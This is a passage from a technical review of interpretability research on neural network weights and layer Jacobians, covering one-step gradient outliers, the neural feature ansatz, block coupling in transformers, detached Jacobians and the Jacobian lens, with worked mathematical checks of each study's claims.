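Training can produce an outlier in a single step. In 2022, Ba and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with output aᵀφ(Wx), where W and a start out random, and trained only W. Suppose the network's initial outputs are negligible and the loss is half the average squared error. After one step with learning rate η on n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), W changes by

ΔW = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (a ∘ φ′(Wxᵢ)) xᵢᵀ,

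where ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Replacing each slope with the average slope μ gives

ΔW ≈ ημ a bᵀ, where b = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

This is a rank-one pattern of strength ημ‖a‖‖b‖. If the network is wide, the deviations of the slopes from their average add many weak directions but no dominant one. For a ReLU network with 768 inputs, 3072 neurons and the weight scale of the earlier random-matrix example, an outlier appears when the pattern's strength exceeds about 0.78. If b has length 1, this happens when η‖a‖ exceeds about 1.57.

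The pattern's input direction is b, which reflects the linear part of the relationship between inputs and labels. Its output direction is a, the direction the second layer uses, so one step is enough to start aligning the two layers.

An outlier of this kind doesn't show that the network has learned anything that will hold for new data. If the labels are random numbers with variance 1 and the 768 input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the length of b is about √(768/n). With 768 examples, that length is about 1, so even meaningless labels can produce an outlier. If the labels depend on one input direction, with no noise, the squared cosine between b and that direction is about 0.5 with 768 examples and 0.91 with 7,680.

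An outlier that reflects a real pattern may still not help much. Ba and colleagues proved that after a small enough gradient step, fitting a new output layer to the changed features improves on the initial random features but can't beat the best linear model of the inputs. A larger step, which produces a larger outlier, can beat that linear model on some tasks.

### The neural feature ansatz

In 2022, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a more general relationship between a layer's weights and the rest of the network, the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, which researchers then test.) If g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input of a layer, it states that after training

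WᵀW ∝ average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the data.

The eigenvectors of the left side are W's right singular vectors, so the ansatz predicts that a layer responds most strongly to the input directions in which a small change would most affect the network's output. If this were always true, we could infer from one layer's weights which of its inputs matter for all the later layers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found high correlations between the two sides in trained fully connected networks. They also built a learning method that trains no hidden layers and instead repeatedly reweights its inputs using the average on the right side. The method's success suggests that this average contains useful information, whether or not neural networks learn the same way.

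The correlations are harder to interpret because W affects both sides of the ansatz. By the chain rule, g(x) = Wᵀp(x), where p(x) is the gradient with respect to the neurons' total inputs, taken just after multiplication by W. The right side is therefore WᵀKW, where K is the average of p(x)p(x)ᵀ. If W is invertible, the ansatz holds exactly when K is proportional to the identity matrix, which means that the output is, on average, equally sensitive in every direction after W. The ansatz can therefore be read as mainly a claim about the later layers. Some correlation between WᵀW and WᵀKW could arise without training, so untrained networks are an essential baseline.

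Deep linear networks show where the ansatz succeeds and where it needs changing. In a two-layer network with perfectly balanced Gram matrices, the right side for the first layer is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Both sides have the same eigenvectors, but the right side is the square of the left. If the first layer's singular values are 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 on the left and 16 and 1 on the right. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.98, so a high correlation doesn't mean they are proportional. For the first layer of a network with L layers, the power is L instead of 2. The original version is exact only if all the nonzero singular values are equal, as they are in the rank-one case that Ji and Telgarsky studied.

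Rescaling ReLU neurons, which can change α without changing the network's function, can also make a network that satisfies the ansatz violate it. If the rescaling makes a neuron's incoming weights 10 times as large, that neuron counts 100 times as much in WᵀW, while the right side for the first layer stays the same. The ansatz also fails under lazy training, because WᵀW then hardly reflects the task, even though the output may have become much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. The ansatz depends on how training balances the weights, and fitting the data well doesn't guarantee it.

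### What carries over to transformers?

The scaling rule for skip connections should apply approximately. GPT-2's developers divided the initial weights of its residual layers by the square root of the number of those layers, which divides their variance by that number. Layer normalization also limits growth. Suppose each block normalizes its input and adds an independent output with the same variance as the initial stream. After l blocks, the stream's variance is l + 1 times its initial value, and normalization reduces the block's response to small changes accordingly. If a block on its own would have χ = 1, the average squared length of a change grows by

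(1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) ⋯ (1 + 1/50) = 51

over 50 blocks instead of 2⁵⁰. The stream's own squared length also grows 51-fold, so the change keeps about the same relative size.

The full spectrum is harder to predict. The theory follows a single vector through independent random layers. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, using weights that depend on those vectors, and the theory can't represent the similarity between positions that results. Training also makes the layers dependent on one another, so freeness fails where the directions one layer writes to have come to match those a later layer reads from. When the random prediction fails, the cause may be such a match or the architecture.

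Gradient flow also preserves the balance between Gram matrices inside some transformer components. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so the difference between their Gram matrices in the head's internal space stays constant during training by gradient flow. This can align the two factors of a QK matrix with each other, but not one head with another. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved that adding a skip connection around a block leaves its conservation laws unchanged. For convolutional networks with skip connections, they also proved that no such law links the last layer of one block to the first layer of the next. The skip connections let each block affect the output without going through the other, so the two gradients no longer have to match. Composition between heads in different layers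 must therefore have another explanation, such as its usefulness for the task.

How well these quantities are conserved also depends on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent on random batches, they drift only slightly if the steps are small. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero, which improves the balance. But language models are usually trained with variants of Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In their numerical tests, two-layer linear networks had no conserved quantities except when each layer had a single weight, and attention layers behaved similarly.

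The one-step outlier is more robust. If the gradient is exactly rank one, the matrix of its signs is also rank one, so the simplified Adam still adds a single strong pattern, but its directions differ from the gradient's. For a gradient direction with Gaussian entries, the cosine between the direction and its signs is about 0.80. So we should expect outliers in transformers to appear early and reflect the data, as the Pythia checkpoints suggest, but not to match the leading gradient directions exactly.

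## What do the layer-by-layer Jacobians of trained networks show?

Automatic differentiation can compute a trained network's Jacobians for any input, so they don't have to be predicted from theory. A residual block's Jacobian is J = I + R, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and R describes how a small change in the input alters what the block adds. Some researchers analyse J and others R, and the choice can change the result completely.

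### Residual alignment in image classifiers

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, computed R for the blocks of residual networks trained to classify images. To compare two blocks i and j, they put block j's leading left singular vectors in the columns of a matrix Uⱼ and its leading right singular vectors in Vⱼ, and then calculated

A = UⱼᵀRᵢVⱼ.

If both blocks have the same leading singular vectors in the same order, A is diagonal and contains block i's singular values. In a trained network, almost every pair of blocks gave a clear diagonal. Exchanging Uⱼ and Vⱼ also gave a diagonal, so the blocks read from and wrote to the same directions. The alignment was absent before training and in networks trained without skip connections.

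In one classifier with 16 blocks, the largest singular value of block i was close to 1/i from about the fifth block on. This explains why an image's representation moves in equal steps along a straight line. If the representation hᵢ points along the shared direction, then hᵢ₊₁ = (1 + 1/i)hᵢ, so its length grows in proportion to i and every block adds the same amount.

Skip connections probably matter because they let every block act on the input directly. For two blocks, the overall Jacobian is

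(I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁.

Without skip connections, only R₂R₁ remains. Block 2's input directions then have to match block 1's output directions, as in a deep linear network, but the two blocks don't need to resemble each other. With skip connections, R₁ and R₂ also contribute separately to the same output, which favours blocks that share the same input directions and the same output directions. Li and Papyan proved a simplified version of this for two classes. They treated the matrices Rᵢ as freely adjustable, penalized their size, and showed that one optimal solution consists of rank-one matrices with the same singular vectors.

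They describe the alignment as typical of models that generalize well, but their fully connected networks classified only 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for a convolutional version. They used strong weight decay, which strengthens the alignment, and did not test transformers.

### Coupled blocks in language models

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, applied the same idea to language models. A transformer block has a separate matrix R for each pair of token positions, describing how a change in the stream at one position alters what the block adds at the other. To compare layers, they used the last token of a prompt for both positions. They kept the K leading singular vectors of each block and measured coupling with the score

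c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K),

where S is the diagonal matrix of block i's K largest singular values, σ₁ to σ_K, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is 1 if A equals S.

Aubry and colleagues list 38 models, 24 base and 14 fine-tuned. Trained models showed clear diagonals across many layers, but untrained models did not. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between nearby layers. Blocks also acted similarly on different tokens in the same prompt, although coupling was less consistent for the matrices that carry changes from one token to another.

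Models with higher average coupling had higher benchmark scores, with an R² of 0.8. Coupling predicted the scores better than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the dimension of the stream. But the models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, and almost any property that changed between those generations would correlate with performance. The correlation was weaker in narrower groups, with an R² of 0.55 among models with 7 billion parameters and 0.39 among models scoring above 45 on the benchmark. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not independent data points.

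The same researchers ran a more controlled comparison by training small vision transformers. Across training checkpoints, coupling and accuracy had an R² of 0.93, but both rise during training, so this is weak evidence that they are related. They also compared 64 models trained with different amounts of weight decay and stochastic depth, a technique that randomly skips blocks during training. Among models that differed only in weight decay, R² was 0.35 without skipping and 0.83 when training skipped blocks at a rate of 30%. Coupling also increased with the skipping rate, as Li and Papyan had found in image classifiers. This makes sense because a block that sometimes has to replace its neighbour benefits from doing something similar.

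The coupling score has a baseline that complicates comparisons between models. If two blocks have unrelated singular vectors, A is close to zero and the score is about

1 − √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).

Unrelated blocks with K equal singular values would score 1 − 1/√K, or 0.68 for K = 10. For the benchmark comparison, Aubry and colleagues set K to a tenth of the stream's dimension. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated blocks would score about 0.95 if their singular values were equal, but close to 0 if one singular value dominated. A model could therefore score higher just because its singular values are more even. The visible diagonals don't have this problem. For the benchmark correlation, subtracting the score for randomly rotated singular vectors would help.

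Aubry and colleagues also report that training straightens the path of a token's state through the layers. They rescale each layer's step to length 1 and divide the number of steps by the distance between the start and end of the resulting path. A straight path scores 1, and a path with L mutually orthogonal steps scores √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. The average was 6.54 for untrained models and 4.25 for trained ones. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.025 between steps, so after training the steps point in only slightly similar directions and the path is still far from straight.

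### From non-normal to near-symmetric layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the full Jacobian J of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobians from 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The null model is OLMo's initial checkpoint, which its developers published.

They then measured self-alignment, the overlap between a layer's output and input directions. If the columns of U and V are the 64 leading left and right singular vectors of J, self-alignment is ‖VᵀU‖²/64. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

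| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Early layers in Llama and Gemma write mostly to directions other than the ones they read, while the Jacobians of late layers are closer to symmetric. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers rotation-dominated, which is confusing because an ordinary rotation is a normal matrix.

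A second measure, the Henrici departure, points the same way:

δ(J) = √(‖J‖² − Σᵢ |λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖,

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of J. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 for a strongly non-normal one. In Llama it falls from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 in a late one.

Both trends come mainly from the skip connection. Adding the identity to R shifts every eigenvalue by 1 but leaves ‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|² unchanged, so

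δ(J) = δ(R) × ‖R‖/‖J‖.

The ratio ‖R‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518 in Llama. Dividing the reported values of δ(J) by these ratios gives a δ(R) of about 0.94 in early layers and 0.91 in late layers, compared with 0.71 for a large random matrix. The blocks' contribution is therefore strongly non-normal at every depth. Fernando and Guitchounts reach the same conclusion from self-alignment, which stays below about 0.20 in Llama once they remove the identity.

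A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose a block adds s times the first coordinate to the second. R has no self-alignment, and J has rows (1, 0) and (s, 1). The squared cosine between J's leading input and output directions is only 0.04 when s is 10, but above 0.99 when s is 0.1. Only the size of the update differs between the two cases, and the weak update makes J look symmetric.

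Layer normalization could help explain why the updates weaken, because it shrinks R as the stream vector gets longer, even if the blocks do similar work. The difference in self-alignment between early and late layers was already 0.34 in the untrained OLMo model. Training reduced self-alignment at every depth but increased this difference only to 0.43.

The paper also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of J are complex. We would expect this from chance, although Fernando and Guitchounts interpret it as evidence that trained transformers route information through rotations. A random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so 98.8% of its eigenvalues are complex. Adding the identity doesn't change this percentage.

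Fernando and Guitchounts also grouped the coordinates of the stream into communities with correlated activations. These communities captured more of J than random groups of the same sizes, but this was true in all 32 layers even before training, so it cannot be attributed to training. A related pattern did emerge during training. At initialization, coordinates whose correlations spanned several communities did not have a significantly larger effect on the output of any layer. They did in 14 of the 32 layers partway through training and in 24 at the end. The difference in a typical layer was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

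### Seven directions out of 4,096

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and computed the product's effective rank from its squared singular values. The last column of the table gives the effective rank for a product of the same number of random Gaussian matrices without skip connections.

| Model | Layers | Dimensions | Effective rank of the product | Random product |
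|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 32 | 4,096 | 326 | 187 |
| OLMo, trained | 32 | 4,096 | 42 | 187 |
| Llama | 32 | 4,096 | 6.7 | 187 |
| Gemma | 42 | 2,560 | 5.9 | 90 |

All three trained models have a much lower rank than the random product, even though skip connections normally raise the rank. The drop in OLMo also shows that training causes much of the concentration. That drop, from 326 to 42, is a factor of about eight, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. The real drop may be larger, because they kept at most 512 directions while multiplying the matrices, which limits how high the untrained value can be.

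The low effective rank shows that Llama amplifies a few input directions far more than the rest. It doesn't establish their conclusions that only about seven of the 4,096 directions survive and that this limits how many independent features the model can pass from input to output. A matrix that multiplies seven directions by 100 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of about 12, even though it loses nothing. Whether the model can still use the other directions depends on how large the signals along them are and on which directions the last matrix uses.

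### Removing the non-normal part

To find out what causes the bottleneck, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's averaged Jacobian in Schur form,

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*.

Here Q is a unitary matrix (the complex equivalent of an orthogonal one), Q* is its inverse, Λ is a diagonal matrix of J's eigenvalues, and N, the non-normal part, has entries only above the diagonal. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), Q is the identity and the only nonzero entry of N is the 10. Setting N to zero leaves the eigenvalues at 0.5 but removes the amplification and raises the effective rank from just above 1 to 2.

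They multiplied N by a constant in every layer and recalculated the effective rank of the product.

| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The middle column differs from the earlier figures for Llama and OLMo because it comes from a separate calculation. In untrained OLMo, changing N had almost no effect. The size of the trained product grew by several orders of magnitude as N increased, which fits the view that the bottleneck comes from amplifying a few directions rather than deleting the others.

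Two control experiments help explain the result. In the first, the researchers replaced N with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm, and the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The bottleneck therefore depends on how the non-normality is arranged, not just its amount. In the second, they kept Λ and N but gave each layer a random Q, which preserves each layer's singular values but destroys any match between the directions of different layers. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, so most of its bottleneck comes from the strong concentration within individual layers. OLMo's rose to 305, so its bottleneck depends on the match between layers.

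Removing N doesn't eliminate the bottleneck in Llama. The effective rank is then 45, which is about 1% of the dimensions and still far below the random product's 187. The order of the eigenvalues in Λ is also arbitrary, and each order gives a different Q and N, and usually a different matrix after N is removed.

Fernando and Guitchounts changed the Jacobians but never ran the altered model on text. Their experiment explains the effective rank of a product of matrices, but we don't know whether removing the non-normal part would change the model's predictions.

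### One token and an average

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobians by taking the state of each sample's last token from a normal run and passing it through each block alone, without the preceding tokens. The derivatives are therefore exact only for a single-token input. With only one token, a head has to give it all its attention, so the head's QK matrix has no effect on the output. If the head would normally give the token a weight of 0.05, the calculation makes the direct path through its OV matrix 20 times too strong. It also leaves out how a change in the token's state would redirect attention to other positions. The MLP layer then receives a different input than it would in the real text.

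Averaging also causes a problem, because a Jacobian composed from each layer's average may not match the layers' combined effect on any particular text, or even their average combined effect. Suppose two successive layers each multiply a direction by 3 on half the texts and by 1 on the rest. Each layer's average factor is 2, so multiplying the averages gives 4. If both layers multiply by 3 on the same texts, the actual combined factor is 9 or 1, with an average of 5. If they do so on opposite halves of the texts, it is always 3.

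Averaging also hides differences between texts. If part of R varied independently across the 1,000 samples, averaging would shrink it about 32-fold but leave the identity at full size. A layer whose R depends strongly on the text would then look more symmetric than it is on any one text. Individual texts might also have strongly amplified directions that nearly vanish from the average, so seven could be the number that the texts share.

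The comparison between untrained and trained OLMo is more robust than the exact values, because both versions went through the same procedure. Other linearizations also show a collapse, including James Golden's detached Jacobians, which hold each nonlinearity at its value for a particular prompt. All the samples in this study were Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show whether code or conversation would give the same directions or rank.

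### Can blocks share directions without feeding each other?

Aubry and colleagues found that blocks at different depths share leading singular vectors. Fernando and Guitchounts measured something different, and found roughly chance-level alignment between the directions one layer writes and those the next layer reads.

| Measure | Directions compared | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling (Aubry and colleagues) | Output with output and input with input, in any two layers | Removed |
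| Self-alignment (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Output with input, in the same layer | Included, then removed |
| Forward alignment (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Output with input of the next layer | Included, then removed |

Suppose every block reads a direction x and writes to a perpendicular direction y, so that R = s·yxᵀ in every layer. All the blocks have the same singular vectors, so the coupling is perfect. But no block reads what another writes, so R₂R₁ and the forward alignment are both zero, and L blocks together add only Ls·yxᵀ. If y were equal to x, each block would amplify the previous block's output and the signal would grow as (1 + s)ᴸ.

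Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling makes a model resemble the same linear step repeated many times, with exponential growth along the shared directions. This requires blocks to write to the same directions they read from. Li and Papyan checked for this in image classifiers, but the coupling score used in the benchmark correlation doesn't measure it. In Llama, the low self-alignment of R suggests that blocks mostly don't write to the directions they read from, at least for the averaged single-token Jacobians.

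The difference in definitions is enough to reconcile the results in early layers, where R dominates J and has different input and output directions, but not in late layers. In Llama's late layers, the self-alignment of J averages 0.56. If two adjacent layers had the same 64 leading input directions, their forward alignment would be similarly high, but it is close to the chance level of 0.016. Even one exact match among the 64 directions would double that level. So adjacent late layers have different leading directions when we include the skip connection. Their matrices R therefore can't be nearly the same, including in size, because J would then have nearly the same leading directions too.

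The sharing in late layers must therefore either be incomplete or depend on how the researchers calculated the Jacobians. Both studies included 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, so architecture is an unlikely explanation. Aubry and colleagues used real prompts with their full context, while Fernando and Guitchounts used single tokens and averages. Calculating coupling and forward alignment from the same Jacobians would show which difference matters.

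Removing the skip connection also reveals some coordination between adjacent layers in OLMo. Forward alignment for R is exactly at chance before training and 3.8 times chance afterwards, with a peak of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. In Llama it is only 1.2 times chance. This agrees with the control experiment, in which random choices of Q destroyed OLMo's bottleneck but left most of Llama's intact. Low forward alignment doesn't rule out communication between individual components. A narrow channel between two attention heads, like those Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2's weights, may not be among the 64 strongest directions of a whole block.

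### Maps fitted to hidden states

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear map to each layer instead of computing derivatives. It ran 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text through each model and used least squares to find the matrix T that best predicts a token's state at one layer from its state at the previous layer. If the states were Gaussian and a layer's output depended only on the token's own state, T would equal the average Jacobian. Real states are not Gaussian, and attention brings in information from other tokens, which affects T when it correlates with the token's own state. T therefore includes the effect of context that the single-token Jacobians leave out, but it does not separate what the layer does from regularities in the text.

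In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank of T was 683 to 740 in the first three layers. It fell to 323 in the fourth and then rose steadily to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues call this a compression-expansion cycle. They report similar cycles in Llama 3.2 1B and a DeepSeek model, but not in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that reads text in both directions.

These figures are not comparable with the seven directions in Llama 3.1. Fu and colleagues count the singular values above some fraction of the largest, instead of using entropy. For the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten of 1, a 5% threshold gives a rank of 11, while entropy gives 1.7. Their ranks also describe single layers. A later layer with a high rank can't restore a distinction that an earlier layer has removed, so the whole product can have a low rank despite an expansion in the last layers.

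The shape of the cycle is also hard to reconcile with the Jacobians. In Llama 3.1, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of J is about a million in the early layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and 100,000 or more near the end. The middle layers therefore scale different directions most evenly, which we would not expect from layers that compress. *CAST*'s anisotropy index, which measures how uneven the singular values are, is also lowest in GPT-2's middle and later layers and rises again only at the end, although the paper's text describes the middle layers as strongly directional.

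In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong calculated separate Jacobians for GPT-2's attention and MLP layers, using sentences of up to 100 tokens as context. The largest singular values were again highest in the first and last layers, so this part of the pattern doesn't depend on single-token inputs. The ratio of the second singular value to the first was higher for attention than for MLP layers, which indicates that attention's effect is less concentrated. Vo and Tong conclude the opposite, that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

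The linear fit in *CAST* gets worse with depth. T's prediction error for GPT-2's states grows from 11% of their norm in the first layer to 38% in the last (about 15% of their squared norm). When Fu and colleagues applied random nonlinear functions to the states before fitting a linear map, the prediction improved and the dip in effective rank disappeared. The compression in the middle layers may therefore be a property of the best linear approximation rather than of the layers themselves.

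## Can a Jacobian that spans many layers be read as concepts?

The effective rank of a product of Jacobians is a single number, so it can't show what information reaches the output. Two recent methods build a linear map to the model's final vector and translate the map's directions into words. The detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output for one prompt almost exactly, while the Jacobian lens is an average over a thousand prompts and doesn't reproduce the output for any of them.

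### Freezing the nonlinear factors

Most nonlinear operations in a transformer multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input. Normalization divides a vector by its own scale. Attention adds up value vectors using weights from the softmax. Swish, the nonlinear function in Qwen models, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held all these factors at the values they take on one particular prompt, which leaves a linear calculation. If the prompt's tokens have input vectors x₀, …, xₖ, the model's final vector is

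y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ,

with a separate matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token. These matrices form the detached Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can compute them once the software treats the frozen factors as constants.

The method suits models whose layers have no bias terms, including many open-weight models. At single precision, the reconstruction's relative error was about 10⁻⁶. A later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

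Swish, x × sigmoid(x), shows that a detached Jacobian can reproduce an output without predicting how that output responds to a change in the input. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid factor gives a slope of 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 reproduces the output. The true derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762. But if x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, whereas the frozen slope predicts only 0.088.

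Golden decomposed the detached matrices into singular vectors and translated these into tokens. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions corresponded to candidate next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which continued the same prompt with "only", the maps from the input to successive layers gave clearly intelligible words by about layer 25.

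### What exact reconstruction leaves out

Matching the output on one prompt is easy in principle and doesn't require understanding the function that produced it. If a function turns a vector x into y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² does too. Golden's matrices are more informative because they combine the model's weights with the factors it used. The low error confirms that the algebra is right, but it isn't evidence that the singular vectors are steps in the computation.

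The frozen factors also leave out much of what an explanation should cover. In the induction circuit, the head attends to "Dalloway" because the second "Mrs" matches information stored there. A detached Jacobian treats the resulting attention weight as a constant, so it can show that "Dalloway" raised its own score but not why the head attended to it. If the second "Mrs" became "Mr", the head would probably attend elsewhere, but the matrices computed for the original text would still copy "Dalloway". Predicting the change would require knowing how the model computes the attention weights.

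Golden also used detached Jacobians to steer models. The matrices came from a middle layer of a model as it processed "The Golden Gate". Golden multiplied a new prompt's input vectors by these matrices and mixed the result into the layer's output. With this change, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a pilot test with one example from each of three models.

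The steering result may depend on only a small part of the map. If one singular value dominates a matrix, almost every input produces a multiple of the same output vector, so the intervention would amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" direction. Such dominance is common in the maps to the final layer. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Comparing the intervention with adding only the leading output direction would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes.

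### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted a map that describes a layer in general. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they computed for each layer ℓ

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′. The average E runs over prompts and over pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. These are true Jacobians, so they include how a change in the stream redirects attention. The researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in each sequence have t′ = t, so the average includes many effects on later tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

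Reading a state with the lens takes four steps:

1. Take the stream vector h at one position in layer ℓ.
2. Multiply it by J_ℓ to estimate what it contributes to the final vector on average.
3. Normalize the result and multiply it by the unembedding, as the model does with its real final vector.
4. Sort the vocabulary by score and look at the top tokens.

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer.

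A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, but the second step multiplies it by the whole state, so the result need not match the model's output, as in the Swish example. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The best predictor was the tuned lens, which uses linear maps trained to match the model's output.

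They don't consider this a defect, because the lens is meant to reveal concepts the model uses but doesn't output. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens ranked those concepts higher than either alternative did. The tuned lens often showed the answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

### Word vectors and singular vectors

If w is a token's unembedding vector, the token's score before normalization is w · J_ℓh, which equals (J_ℓᵀw) · h. Each token therefore has its own word vector, J_ℓᵀw, in each layer, and the lens measures how strongly the state h points along that vector.

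The vocabulary determines these word vectors, whereas the singular vectors of J_ℓ are selected by how strongly the map stretches them. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the word vectors can't all be orthogonal, as singular vectors are, and one word vector can combine many singular directions. Suppose J_ℓ doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged. Its right singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two words with the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the word vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), which each combine both singular directions and have a cosine of 0.6.

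Overlapping word vectors are better suited to superposition, but because there are more vectors than dimensions, a state can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a sum of only a few word vectors with no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 word vectors were typically active above the level expected from random directions, but they explained at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond that level.

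### Averaging before or after multiplying

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the layers' Jacobians and then averaged the products, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian first and then multiplied the averages. In an extreme case, the second method can miss a signal completely. Suppose two layers each multiply a signal by +1 on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, and both use the same sign on any given prompt. The product is 1 on every prompt, so the average product is 1. But each layer's average is 0, so the product of the averages is 0. So the lens might not have the bottleneck of about seven directions that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama.

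Averaging the products still cancels effects that change sign from one prompt to another, so the lens keeps only those that are consistent across texts. This helps explain why it can reveal intermediate concepts. A representation of "spider" should raise the score of "8" when the question is about legs, but rarely otherwise. It may lead to the word "spider" in many more contexts, so averaging preserves that link while diluting the link to "8". For the same reason, J_ℓ can't describe the step from "spider" to "8", and an intervention is needed to show that the model takes it.

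### Turning a spider into an ant

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the state's coordinates along the word vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

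They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unspoken intermediate with another item from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping intermediates took effect earlier than swapping answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it less likely that the vector for "spider" worked only because it overlapped with the one for "8".

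In a stricter test, the researchers compared the word vectors with other directions that represent the same concept. They built a concept's direction from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a sum of a few word vectors and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately, both in two-step questions and in a task where the model selects an item from a category and names it.

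| What the researchers exchanged | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Single word vectors | 60% | 88% |
| The part made of word vectors | 61% | 59% |
| The remainder | 28% | 5% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word-vector coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The part made of word vectors accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance in the two-step questions and 6 to 7% in the naming task. The naming result is less surprising, because a word vector's definition involves its effect on the model saying the word. The two-step result is stronger evidence, because the model never says the intermediate concept and answers with a different word.

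The swaps often failed in a broader test. The researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in questions about facts such as a country's capital or language. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Failures were more common when the original word vector was weakly active. The model may represent numbers along other directions, or it may calculate with them in a way the lens can't detect.

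### A visible concept that the task doesn't use

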